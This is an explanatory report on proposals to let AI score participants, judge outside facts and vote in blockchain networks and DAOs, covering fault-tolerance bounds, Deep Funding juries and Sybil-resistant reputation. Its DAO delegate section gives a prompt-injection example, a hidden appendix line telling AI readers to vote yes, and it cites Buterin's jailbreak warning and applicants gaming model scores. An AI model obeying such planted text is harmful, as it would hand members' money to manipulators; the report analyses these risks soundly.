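# Using AI to manage trust and consensus in blockchain networks

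## Blockchains, agreement and the decisions AI is proposed to take

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly. They add entries in batches called blocks. Each block contains a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the block before it, so changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. Consensus is the procedure the computers use to agree on one version of the record. Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two best-known blockchains, use it to let strangers pay one another without a bank keeping the accounts.

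The rules of such a network are public, and anyone can run the software to check that a new block follows them. The rules don't settle which participants deserve trust, whether a claim about the outside world is true, or how a group that holds money on the blockchain should spend it. People and simple formulas have mostly decided these questions so far, but some researchers and companies now propose using AI to decide them. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 academic papers and 20 industry projects. They found only isolated studies of AI taking part in consensus and governance, and no common account of how to keep such systems secure.

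### One payment, from signature to final record

Suppose that Ana pays Ben one ether (ETH), the currency of Ethereum. The steps below follow *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide on Ethereum's own website.

Ana's wallet program signs the payment with her private key, a secret number that only she should hold, and specifies the tip she offers for including it. The wallet sends the signed payment to one of the network's computers, called a node. The node checks that the signature is hers and that her balance covers the amount, puts the payment on a waiting list and passes it to other nodes, which do the same.

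In each 12-second period, called a slot, the software picks one validator at random to propose the next block. A validator is a computer, with its operator, that checks and votes on new entries. The proposer executes payments from its waiting list, which lowers Ana's balance and raises Ben's, and broadcasts the block. Other nodes then execute the same payments themselves. A randomly chosen committee of validators votes in each slot, and a member signs a vote for the block if it is valid and extends the chain with the most votes. Ana's payment is now in the record, but it could still drop out because slow messages can leave two parts of the network with different latest blocks. The software then follows the branch with the greater weight of votes.

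An epoch is 32 slots, or a little over six minutes, and every active validator votes once in that time. The first block of each epoch serves as a checkpoint. When validators who hold at least two thirds of all the ether on deposit vote for a link between two checkpoints, the later one becomes "justified" and the earlier one, already justified in the previous round, becomes "finalized". Finalization takes about 15 minutes in a healthy network. Anyone who reversed Ana's payment after that would forfeit at least a third of all the ether on deposit, so Ben can treat the money as his.

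This procedure requires no judgement. The checks on signatures and balances have yes-or-no answers, and every computer that repeats them gets the same result.

### How many faulty validators a network can tolerate

Some validators will break down, and some may cheat. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a participant may behave arbitrarily, including by lying or sending different messages to different peers. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, while traitors among them try to prevent agreement.

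Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. The commander may be loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to obey him and attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey an order to retreat. If the commander is the traitor and gave both orders, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. From this case Lamport and colleagues derived the general rule that, with unsigned messages, tolerating *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals. They also showed that the problem can be solved for any number of traitors if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge.

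Signatures do not remove the limit on the internet, where messages can also arrive late. In 2002 Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, gave a short argument that starts from delay and reaches the same figure: *n* validators can tolerate *f* Byzantine ones only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

They reasoned about a stored value that one user writes and another later reads, but the same count works for two successive votes. Up to *f* validators may never answer, so the network must be able to proceed once *n* − *f* have voted. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. The *f* silent validators may be honest but slow, in which case *f* of those that voted may be faulty. The overlap is therefore certain to include only *n* − 3*f* honest members. It needs at least one, because an honest validator will not approve contradictory records, so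 *n* − 3*f* must be at least 1.

With 16 validators, *f* is 5. A decision takes 11 votes, any two groups of 11 share at least 6 members, and at most 5 of those are faulty. If 6 validators were faulty, the network could count on only 10 votes, and two groups of 10 may share just 4 members, all of which could be faulty. With 100 validators, *f* is 33, a decision takes 67 votes, and any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members. Tolerating one more faulty validator would require a network of 103.

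Many blockchains count voting power instead of the number of participants. Cosmos' *What is CometBFT*, the documentation of a widely used consensus program, states that the guarantee holds as long as less than one third of the total voting power is Byzantine. One operator with 40 percent of the power could therefore break the guarantee.

### Who may take part, and what cheating costs

The bound gives no protection if one person can enter a thousand validators under a thousand names. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain votes, ratings or influence. New accounts cost almost nothing, so open networks tie influence to something scarce.

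Proof of work ties influence over consensus to computing power. It was the earliest defence against Sybil attacks on consensus, according to *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), and Bitcoin still uses it. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, compare it to drawing a lottery. Computers called miners feed randomly chosen numbers into a hash function, and a miner whose output falls below a set threshold may add the next block. Running one machine under a thousand names doesn't improve its chance of winning. In their example, five honest miners have 20 units of computing power each, so an attacker who wants to replace a recent block needs more than 100 units to outpace them all together. The drawback is energy use, as Bitcoin uses about as much electricity in a year as Poland.

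Proof of stake, which Ethereum adopted in September 2022, ties influence to money. An operator deposits a stake of at least 32 ETH for each validator, and the network can confiscate part or all of it, a penalty called slashing. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, another guide from Ethereum's website, lists three grounds for slashing: proposing two different blocks for the same slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" another, effectively rewriting history. A slashed validator with 32 ETH immediately loses 0.0078125 ETH and begins a 36-day removal from the network. A second penalty on day 18 grows with the amount of stake slashed around the same time, so a lone offender loses a small share of its stake, while participants in a mass attack can lose all of it.

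All three offences produce signed messages that contradict each other, and anyone can verify the contradiction. Honest misjudgement is not slashed. A validator that votes late or for the wrong checkpoint loses its reward and pays a routine penalty of similar size, but it remains a validator. Slashing therefore works well against provable double-dealing but does little to help judge whether an opinion was sound.

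### Why honest validators must compute the same result

Castro and Liskov require the operations that a network replicates to be deterministic, meaning that machines that process the same sequence of instructions must produce the same results. For this reason, Cosmos warns programmers against several ordinary software features, including random numbers without a fixed starting value, the system clock and floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of handling decimals. If two honest validators execute Ana's payment and get balances that differ in the last digit, they will vote for different records. Other validators cannot tell an honest validator that disagrees from a dishonest one. AI makes the requirement harder to meet because two honest validators that run the same model may get different answers.

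Conventional software can fail in this way too. On February 24, 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* records that three of the five teams that write the software for executing transactions had set the wrong address for validators' deposits. When a deposit came in, their programs accepted an invalid block. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that a large majority of the network ran one of these programs and voted for the block. The chain split and went for a long period without finalizing anything, even though nobody had lied.

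The teams corrected the address quickly, but the votes already cast still counted. Developers of Lighthouse, another Ethereum program, had to add a setting that let operators name the bad block by hand and make their machines ignore it. Castro and Liskov had described this limitation two decades earlier. Replication brings little benefit when the machines are likely to fail together, and it cannot mask a software error that occurs in all of them at once. The one-third limit on the number of faults does not ensure that faults will stay below it.

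### Programs, outside facts and votes

Blockchains also store programs called smart contracts, which run as written when somebody calls them. For example, a lending contract can hold a borrower's collateral and sell it without a loan officer as soon as its value falls too low to cover the loan.

To do this, the contract needs a price from an oracle, a service that brings outside facts into a blockchain. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, points out that a blockchain can guarantee the integrity of data once recorded, but not that the data were true when they arrived. The lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million this way in February 2026. Xia and colleagues recount that an error in configuring its oracle priced cbETH, a token backed by staked ether, at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. The contracts ran as written, and a cascade of forced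 sales followed.

Using several reporters instead of one guards against a single bad source, but it makes Sybil attacks possible. In Orisi, an early oracle for Bitcoin, anonymous reporters voted on the data. Caldarelli notes that they could collude and that one agent could impersonate several of them.

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), such as the lending service Compound, is a group whose members govern its money and rules by vote, with smart contracts carrying out some of the results. Members usually get one vote per token, so splitting tokens among ten accounts gives a member no extra votes. This avoids the Sybil problem but favours the rich. Turnout in DAOs is generally low, and Xia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 370 proposals at Compound and the exchange Uniswap in which three to five voters were enough to determine the outcome of most votes.

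Members who lack the time to vote can often lend their votes to a delegate, who may be a person or a program. If 300 members with 200 tokens each choose the same delegate, that delegate casts 60,000 votes without owning any tokens. Xia and colleagues see a risk that one capable AI delegate could collect the votes of many users.

A delegate of this kind would probably run on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and operate software. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to control the model by adding text to something it will read. For example, someone applying to a DAO for a grant could add a line deep in the appendix telling any AI reader that the finance committee has already approved the request and that the correct vote is yes. A model may treat this line as an instruction, even though a human member would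 find it odd.

### Three decisions for AI

The proposals concern three kinds of decision. One is scoring participants. A trust score is a number, computed from past behaviour or ratings, that helps decide how far to rely on someone. It can determine who may validate or how much weight an oracle's report receives. Chainlink, a large oracle provider, has explored AI-driven risk scores for this purpose, according to Caldarelli. If the inputs and formula are public, anyone can recompute and dispute a score, and a bad one can be corrected in the next round. By then, though, it may have shut out an honest participant or promoted a dishonest one.

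AI could also judge contents, such as whether a transaction looks fraudulent, or outside facts, such as whether an event that triggers an insurance payment took place. Supra, another oracle project, has proposed nodes run by AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions. The agents would lock up collateral and gain or lose money depending on how well they perform. Caldarelli expects AI to help filter bad data and choose sources, but not to remove the underlying difficulty, because a model depends on outside inputs that the blockchain cannot verify. Mistakes can also be hard to undo, since a contract may act on a false answer before anyone checks it.

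The last kind of decision is voting on rules and money. An AI agent reads a proposal and votes, either for one member or as a delegate for many. No calculation can show that the vote was correct, so members can only judge whether it matched what they wanted. If a smart contract carries out the result automatically, it may transfer the money before they have checked.

Some projects use AI training only as the work that secures a chain. Xia and colleagues describe WekaCoin, in which participants compete to train machine-learning models instead of solving hash puzzles. Cao and colleagues propose a scheme in which miners earn chances to add a block by training part of a model. The resulting models are a by-product of consensus and are not used to decide whom to trust, what is true or how to vote.

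## Written plans for handing decisions to AI

Most proposals to let AI vote or spend a group's money are still papers, forum posts or draft standards. They are good evidence of intent, but even a clear and detailed plan can fail in use. Most cite the same complaint, that few DAO members vote and a handful of large holders decide the results.

### Who votes now

Cong and colleagues, in *Centralised Governance in Decentralised Organisations*, examined 2,988 DAO proposals. Voters cast an average of 6.3 percent of the eligible votes, and on half of the proposals they cast 2.2 percent or less. The tenth of voters with the most voting power held 76.2 percent of it on average, and the largest voter held 37.5 percent. The median proposal had 86 voters, so its top tenth would be eight or nine accounts.

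Cong and colleagues contrast this turnout with 70 to 80 percent at traditional companies. In *Discussion*, a response to their work, Bena calls the comparison difficult because mutual funds have to vote their shares, whereas token holders can choose which proposals are worth their time, and late voters in a DAO can see how earlier ones voted. Consistent with this, the winning option received more than 99 percent of the votes on half of the proposals, so one more ballot would not have changed the result. Some of the low turnout is probably due to token holders sensibly saving effort.

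An AI agent also usually can't vote with tokens that its user has left at an exchange, however well it understands the user's views. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* describes European Central Bank research that found 16 percent of the tokens of Aave, a lending service, at exchanges. The researchers could not tell how many of these belonged to customers.

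In the same research, most of the busiest voters were delegates. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, a study of 48 DAOs, lists delegation among three mechanisms that DAOs introduced to improve security or participation but that also contribute to the concentration of power. AI delegates could likewise concentrate power even as they raise turnout.

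### Four levels of hand-over

The plans differ in how much they leave to people. The table shows four levels, using the example of a DAO that receives a grant request.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Summarizes the request and recommends a vote | Vote |
| Action with human approval | Prepares a decision | Approve or reject it before it takes effect |
| Action within limits | Decides grants up to a set amount | Set the limit and decide larger grants |
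| Action alone | Decides every grant | Read about the result afterwards |

Xia and colleagues call their three levels assistive, semi-automatic and automatic. "Semi-automatic" can cover both of the middle rows, which carry different risks. With human approval, a bad decision does no harm if somebody notices it in time. When the AI acts within limits, the DAO accepts some bad decisions and caps the harm they can do.

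### NEAR's roadmap

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has outlined a plan that covers most of this scale. It starts with assistants that explain proposals to members, which counts as advice. Next come AI delegates that learn each member's preferences. These delegates would act within limits if members kept some decisions for themselves, such as large payments, and would otherwise act alone. The final step is possibly an AI chief executive.

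The last step gives the AI a different kind of power, as well as more of it. A delegate votes on questions that others raise, so members can compare its votes with their own views. A chief executive also chooses which questions to raise. Members who see only the finished proposals would struggle to notice an option the executive never proposed.

### How QOC DAO would score a proposal

Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, offer a more exact design. QOC stands for question, option and criteria, a method from the study of design decisions. The question is usually whether to support a proposal, and the options are Yes and No. The DAO fixes its criteria in advance and gives each one a weight *w* of up to 100. Participants then give each option a score *e* from 0 to 100 on each criterion. The total for an option is

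*S* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ,

where *m* is the number of criteria, and the option with the higher total wins. Suppose a DAO uses three criteria and its members' average scores are as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Score for Yes | Score for No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the DAO's mission | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| Technical feasibility | 35 | 70 | 40 |
| Financial sustainability | 25 | 30 | 80 |

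Yes receives 3,200 + 2,450 + 750 = 6,400 points and No receives 4,600, so the proposal passes. The applicant also learns that members doubt its finances, which a plain count of votes would not show. But the result depends heavily on the weights, so whoever sets them can decide the outcome of many votes before anyone reads a proposal. With weights of 20, 20 and 60, for example, the same scores give Yes 4,800 points and No 6,200.

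Jansen and Verdot would introduce the method in three stages. In the first, members do all the scoring and the AI makes no decisions. The software weights each member's scores by voting power, which may depend on tokens or reputation. If it depends on tokens, members with many tokens keep their advantage.

To defend against manipulation, the software may also discard scores far from the average, but this could discard honest scores and keep manipulated ones. If nine members score a proposal's security at 80 and one scores it at 10, the average is 73 and the lone score is three standard deviations below it. That member may be cheating, or may be the only one who found a flaw. If five of ten members collude to give 100 while the others give 40, every score is one standard deviation from the average, so a cutoff of two standard deviations would discard none of them.

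In the second stage, software creates AI agents to represent groups with an interest in the proposal, such as users or technical experts. The agents score the proposal, and human members approve or reject the combined recommendation. In the third stage, the agents' result becomes final without human review. The design has no intermediate stage in which agents can decide only small grants without human approval.

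Jansen and Verdot describe the final stage as unbiased, but people still choose the criteria and weights. The agents' information about each group comes from manually written descriptions or from earlier proposals and discussions. Members who never vote or post leave little for an agent to learn from, yet the plan is meant to make up for their absence. The evidence is a trial of the scoring method on past votes at one DAO, in which the models matched the members' decisions at most two thirds of the time.

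### Buterin's objection and his voting agents

A DAO at the third stage would also give applicants a strong reason to manipulate the agents. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin raised this objection in a post on September 13, 2025, which the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reproduced. He wrote that if an AI allocates funding, people will put a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) plus "gimme all the money" in as many places as they can. He was responding to a demonstration that a new ChatGPT feature could be used to steal private information.

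Filtering out hidden commands would not stop all manipulation. Buterin compared milder manipulation to "wearing a suit to look impressive and trustworthy while you defraud people", according to the news site AMBCrypto. An applicant could learn which phrases and formats raise a model's scores and use them without hiding any commands.

In February 2026 Buterin proposed a different use of AI, giving each member a personal agent. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* describes agents that are trained on a user's past actions and vote automatically in DAOs. In Buterin's proposal, the agent also consults its user when an issue seems important and the user's view is unclear. The agent therefore acts within limits, but it judges for itself when it has reached them.

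Personal agents avoid the main weakness of a single AI treasurer because an attacker has to sway many agents that may hold different views. This protection weakens if most members use the same language model, because one well-placed sentence in a proposal could then mislead most of their agents at once, much as one software error misled most of the validators on Holesky.

BeTrueCore accepts that low turnout and concentrated power are problems but proposes returning the vote to people and protecting it with cryptography. Secret ballots can help members who hide their opinions under social pressure, which BeTrueCore counts as part of the problem. They don't help members who lack the time to read proposals, which is the problem Buterin's agents address.

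### Competing models and a human jury

Buterin prefers to divide up money through what he calls info finance, in which anyone may enter a model or a prediction and a human jury checks a sample of the answers. *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, by an organizer at the Ethereum Foundation, compares this to a teacher who can grade only 100 of 1,000 assignments. AI models grade all of them, and the teacher's 100 grades show which models to rely on.

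Deep Funding is an attempt to apply this to the free software on which Ethereum depends. Jurors compare two projects at a time and estimate how many times more valuable one is than the other. Models then predict what the jury would say about every project. People set the total and supply the judgments, and the models determine how to split the money within those limits.

The human sample was not very reliable. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (2025) covers 611 comparisons that 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025. When two jurors compared the same pair of Ethereum's main components, they chose the same project 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. That figure rests on only 60 pairs, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Agreement was 89 percent for a more varied set of supporting software, though on just 28 pairs. Jurors who took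 longer did not seem to judge better.

The estimates of relative value were even less reliable. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' software, reports that jurors typically called one project five times as valuable as another. The set of values that best fitted all their comparisons had a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. Combined with the other answers, this gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, an effect the juror had no way to see.

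The organizers first used the jury's answers to distribute money in late 2025. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, their later status report, counts 30 entries in a contest to predict the jury's views of 45 projects. The winning model's figures determined each project's share. Entries did not have to use a language model, and one competitor explained in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that his script fitted 45 scores to 374 of the jurors' comparisons and used no other data. Hidden text in project descriptions cannot influence a program like this because it does not read them, but it also has no information beyond what the jurors expressed.

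The organizers also ran a prediction market, in which traders bet more than $10,000 on their forecasts. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. This shows that some of them could predict the jury's judgments, but not that the jury was right about which software deserved the money.

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta discuss this gap in *Deep Funding*. They write the jury's expected score for a project as *w* + *b*, where *w* is the share of credit the project truly deserves and *b* is the jurors' average bias. A trader who knows the bias will keep buying or selling until the price reaches *w* + *b*, and the funding will then reproduce the jury's mistake. They propose hiding the jurors' identities while trading is open, since traders who cannot predict *b* do best to aim for *w*. This helps against the biases of particular jurors, but not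 against biases most jurors share, because traders can learn those from published results.

### A larger round with few jurors

Gitcoin, an organization that funds open-source software, approved $350,000 for the next round. According to the status report, the organizers used the winning model to choose the top 80 of 201 new candidates. They then removed some by hand, carried over 44 projects from the trial and added their own project, for a total of 98. Market prices would set each project's share.

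Suppose a project's price entitles it to $35,000. A second market estimates its "originality", the share of its value that comes from its own work rather than from other software it uses. At 80 percent, the project keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000. It could try to keep the full amount by buying originality tokens until their price reached 100 percent. If jurors later settled on 80 percent, each token would pay 80 cents, and the project would lose up to 20 cents per token.

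The organizers regard this loss as a deterrent, but the project would also have gained $7,000 in funding. It would still profit unless it had to buy at least 35,000 tokens. That number depends on how much other traders are willing to bet against it, and when the organizers wrote their report, trades across the whole market totaled $1,500. Yeung and colleagues had suggested that the jury's score could override the market price, which would remove the gain for any project the jury examined.

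Jurors were hard to find as well. Niemerg's new software drew about 50 logins in three months, and about 20 people completed the process, even though Buterin had publicized it. Most of the useful answers came from personal requests, and the best came from sitting down with a project's maintainers, the programmers who look after its code. An entrant in this round complained in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that the signal from jurors was even sparser and weaker than before. Three people would decide which judgments were reasoned well enough to count, which the status report calls a significant power.

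To make the work easier, Niemerg gave jurors AI-written summaries and showed them an AI model's recommended answer beside each comparison. Jurors liked the summaries and felt more confident. But the jury is meant to check the models independently, and seeing a model's answer first may influence a juror's own. Agreement between jury and models could then rise without either becoming more accurate. A fair test would have some jurors answer without the recommendation.

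### A draft standard for group decisions

Deep Funding and the voting plans each need their own way to record who decided what. The ERC-8436 proposal would provide a common one. ERC numbers identify proposed conventions for programs on Ethereum, and ERC-8436 entered the official repository as a draft on October 14, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*, it covers decisions by authorized groups of AI agents, people or smart contracts. Two linked registries would store the group's policies, the issues it has to decide, the ballots and the results. The proposal also includes an appeals procedure.

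The smart contract that relies on a recorded decision, not the registries, would move money or take any other outside action. ERC-8436 could therefore serve any level of delegation: one contract might treat a vote by agents as advice and wait for a person, while another might pay at once. If the contract paid at once, an appeal might succeed only after the recipient had spent the money. A complete record would still help members identify which agents had voted for the payment, but it would not show whether those agents had followed their users' wishes.

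ERC-8436 is still a draft, so nobody has adopted it as a standard. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI had reached their final form. They also caution that developers use many drafts before they are final, so draft status is a poor guide to how soon ERC-8436 might matter.

### Whether members could take back control

Several of these plans assume that a DAO can start with AI advice and hand over more decisions as trust grows. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about this approach. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and participation. As AI replaces these contributions, the paper argues, people lose influence, even if each replacement looks sensible and no AI system seeks power.

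In a DAO, members might stop reading proposals if their AI agents voted well enough. Applicants would start writing for the agents, discussion would mostly stop, and members who used to spot inflated budgets would lose practice or leave. Members could still switch off their agents after a failure, but few would know enough to vote well without them. If the agents also voted on the DAO's rules, restoring human control might require a majority consisting mostly of agents' votes.

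Inattentive voters arguably have little control to lose by handing their votes to an AI agent. Someone who holds 200 tokens and never votes has no effect on the outcome, and the turnout figures suggest that most token holders are in this position. An agent would give them more influence if it usually voted as they would want.

The reply is persuasive for those members, but it leaves out the few who do pay attention. A DAO with 86 active voters relies on them to read budgets and question applicants, and it loses that scrutiny if they hand over their votes too. Absent members can also still return when something important is at stake. In Cong and colleagues' data, turnout on one proposal reached 99.4 percent, although the group may have been very small.

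Deep Funding offers some evidence for both sides. Expert attention was scarce before AI took over the work, which fits the reply. Niemerg then had AI fill in the weights for each project's supporting software, so maintainers corrected perhaps four to seven entries in a list instead of making comparisons. One maintainer argued that a component deserved more weight because of upcoming work the AI did not know about. Human knowledge still improved the result, but a few months of use cannot show whether people would keep that knowledge after years of only correcting a machine's answers.

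The risk also depends on who can reverse the handover. A member can stop using a personal agent without asking anyone. In the last stage of QOC DAO, members would have to decide collectively to reverse the handover, but they are no longer asked to vote, and Jansen and Verdot do not describe how they would make that decision.

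## What can be proved about trust scores and AI validators

Plans such as QOC DAO can fail for reasons their designers never wrote down. Mathematical results are narrower, but their assumptions are explicit, and their conclusions hold for every system that meets those assumptions. Researchers have proved such results about trust scores, delegated votes and validators that make honest mistakes.

### Validators that make honest mistakes

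Castro and Liskov's bound, *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, assumes that up to *f* validators may do anything and the rest compute the right answer. This assumption is reliable for Ana's payment because checking a balance is mechanical. It is less reliable if validators use language models to judge, for example, whether a flood that triggers an insurance payment took place. A language model normally picks each word at random from several likely ones, so it may answer yes on one run and no on the next. It may also be wrong every time. An honest validator can therefore sign a false statement without breaking any rule.

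The number of validators that answer correctly is therefore random, and nobody can guarantee that it will stay above two thirds.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, add honest mistakes to the arithmetic. Suppose that *f* of *N* validators are Byzantine and that an entry needs *q* votes. When an entry is false, at most *e* honest validators wrongly vote for it. When an entry is true, at most *u* honest validators fail to support it because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. The network then needs to meet three conditions:

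- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that a false entry cannot collect enough votes
- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two contradictory entries cannot both pass
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a true entry can pass even if every Byzantine validator withholds its vote

The second condition does not include *e* or *u*. It relies on the same overlap between groups of voters as Castro and Liskov's bound, and an honest validator in the overlap votes only once, however poor its judgement. Honest mistakes therefore cannot split the record in two, but they can put a false entry into a record that everybody accepts or keep a true entry out of it.

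He and Yu also prove that no way of counting votes can rule out a false entry by itself. The same validators could sign the same votes whether or not the flood happened. A rule that uses only the votes would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one. The network needs something more, such as an independent check of the facts or good evidence that few honest validators will be wrong at once.

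Even agreement is not guaranteed. The classical theorem establishes only that a suitable procedure exists, and prompted language models often failed to agree in the experiments reported in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026).

### One hundred validators and one shared model

Suppose a network has 100 validators. Twenty are Byzantine, and each of the 80 honest ones gives the wrong answer to 5 percent of questions. The most cautious approach is to count every honest error as a Byzantine fault. A network of 100 tolerates 33 faults, so the guarantee holds for up to 13 honest errors.

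If the validators err independently, about 4 of the 80 will be wrong on a typical question. The chance that at least 14 are wrong is

P(*X* ≥ 14) = Σ C(80, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁸⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 14 to 80,

where C(80, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* validators out of 80. This comes to about 4 in 100,000.

Now suppose that all 80 validators run the same model and make the same mistakes. On any question, they are all right or all wrong, so the chance of failure is 5 in 100. That is more than 1,000 times as high as before, although each validator is just as accurate.

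Under He and Yu's conditions, the failure to expect is a stalled true entry rather than an accepted false one. If an entry needs 67 votes, 14 honest errors can stall a true entry, because only 66 honest votes remain and the Byzantine validators can withhold theirs. For a false entry to pass, 47 honest validators would have to vote for it along with the 20 Byzantine ones. The table compares three cases, assuming that the Byzantine validators do as much damage as they can.

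| How the 80 honest validators err | Chance that a true entry stalls | Chance that a false entry passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 in 100,000 | Less than 1 in 10³⁹ |
| In four groups of 20, each sharing its own model | 19 in 100 | 5 in 10,000 |
| All together | 5 in 100 | 5 in 100 |

With four models that err independently, a false entry passes only if at least three are wrong at once. That makes false entries about 100 times rarer than with a single model. But true entries stall more often, because an error by any one model removes 20 votes. Members may accept a delay for a grant that can wait a day, but a lending contract that needs a price immediately could lose money.

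Changing the number of votes required does not help when all validators share a model. If the network lowered it to 61, the smallest number that prevents contradictory entries, a true entry would stall only if 20 honest validators erred. The chance of that is about 2 in a billion with independent errors but still 5 in 100 with a shared model. More generally, He and Yu prove that if copies of one model have enough votes to pass an entry, the risk of a false entry is at least the chance that the copies wrongly approve it together, and adding copies cannot lower that risk.

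This conflicts with the requirement that honest validators compute the same result. If every validator ran the same model with the randomness switched off, their answers would be much easier to match, but they would all make the same mistakes. Using different models helps only if they fail on different questions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that even models from different families may share training sources and biases, so having many suppliers is weak evidence of independence.

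### Why cheap new accounts hurt newcomers

A network could also try to reduce errors and cheating by scoring validators on their past work. Scores deter cheating only if a cheat cannot discard a bad one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when anyone can take a new name for free.

In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them, and everyone can see the history of every name.

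If players have to keep their names, others can punish a cheat in the next round and still treat newcomers well. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, take a new name, be treated well as a newcomer and cheat again. One solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them at first. A player who cheats and changes names then gains 1 extra point now but loses 2 at the next meeting with an established player, who takes a point instead of giving one. Players who are likely enough to stay for that meeting do better by being honest.

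Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement in a large group can achieve much more cooperation than this if players occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious. A cheat can always come back as a newcomer, so the group cannot treat cheats worse than newcomers, and any penalty harsh enough to deter cheating must also fall on honest newcomers. In theory, the players could avoid penalizing newcomers by all refusing to cooperate after a single offence by anyone, but then one mistake would end cooperation for everybody.

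An entry fee lets a group trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out people who would gain less than the fee from joining. The 32 ETH deposit for an Ethereum validator has a similar effect, although an honest operator eventually gets the deposit back.

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A certificate provider gives each person one permanent pseudonym for a community, unconnected to their real name. Newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment before they are trusted, but the community has to trust the provider to prevent anyone from registering twice. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the person or company responsible, because an operator can easily restart the same model as a new agent.

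### Why ratings alone cannot expose fake accounts

A cheat can also use many names at once. In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that no "symmetric" reputation score can prevent an attacker from gaining rank this way. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if relabeling the accounts does not change the results. Such a score depends only on the pattern of ratings and gives no account a special position. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, is symmetric.

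In the basic argument, an attacker copies the whole network. Suppose ten members of a DAO rate one another and Carla gets the highest score. The attacker creates ten accounts that rate one another in the same way. The network now has two identical halves, and a symmetric scoring method must give matching accounts the same score, so the fake Carla ties with the real one. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger version of the theorem in which the attacker may add only one account.

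The theorem covers every formula, including one that an AI system has learned. Training cannot help if the system uses only ratings and treats all accounts alike. The system could use other evidence, such as an account's age or stake, but its protection would depend on how hard that evidence is to fake. The theorem shows that each symmetric score fails in some networks, not that an attack will succeed in every network.

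The theorem does not apply to scores that measure trust from a chosen starting point, such as a member everybody already trusts. The max-flow method treats ratings as pipes of different widths and calculates how much trust can flow from the starting point to each account. If honest members give an attacker's accounts 10 units of trust in total, none of those accounts can score more than 10, because all the trust they receive has to flow through the honest members' ratings.

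The attacker can still rise in the ranking by lowering someone else's score. Suppose that the attacker has 10 units and Carla has 12, 8 of which reach her through the attacker. The attacker splits into two unlinked accounts, one that receives trust and one that rates Carla. Carla falls to 4 units, while the attacker's first account keeps its 10 and now ranks above her.

According to Loiseau, PathRank also prevents this. It scores an account by its single best path from the starting point. An attacker can cut only the paths that run through its own accounts, and the accounts at the end of those paths already rank below it. The disadvantage is that PathRank ignores corroboration, so fifty good ratings may count for no more than the best one.

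Both methods give power to whoever chooses the starting point. Members could each start from themselves, but their scores would then differ, and a blockchain needs its members to agree on who may validate. If the members choose one starting point for everyone, they create an authority that attackers can try to capture.

Even a max-flow score can be profitable to attack. The attacker with 10 units can open five accounts and pass the full 10 to each, because each account's score is calculated separately. If the DAO rewarded every account with at least 5 units, the attacker would collect five rewards. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose members do work for one another and proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's to prevent profitable attacks.

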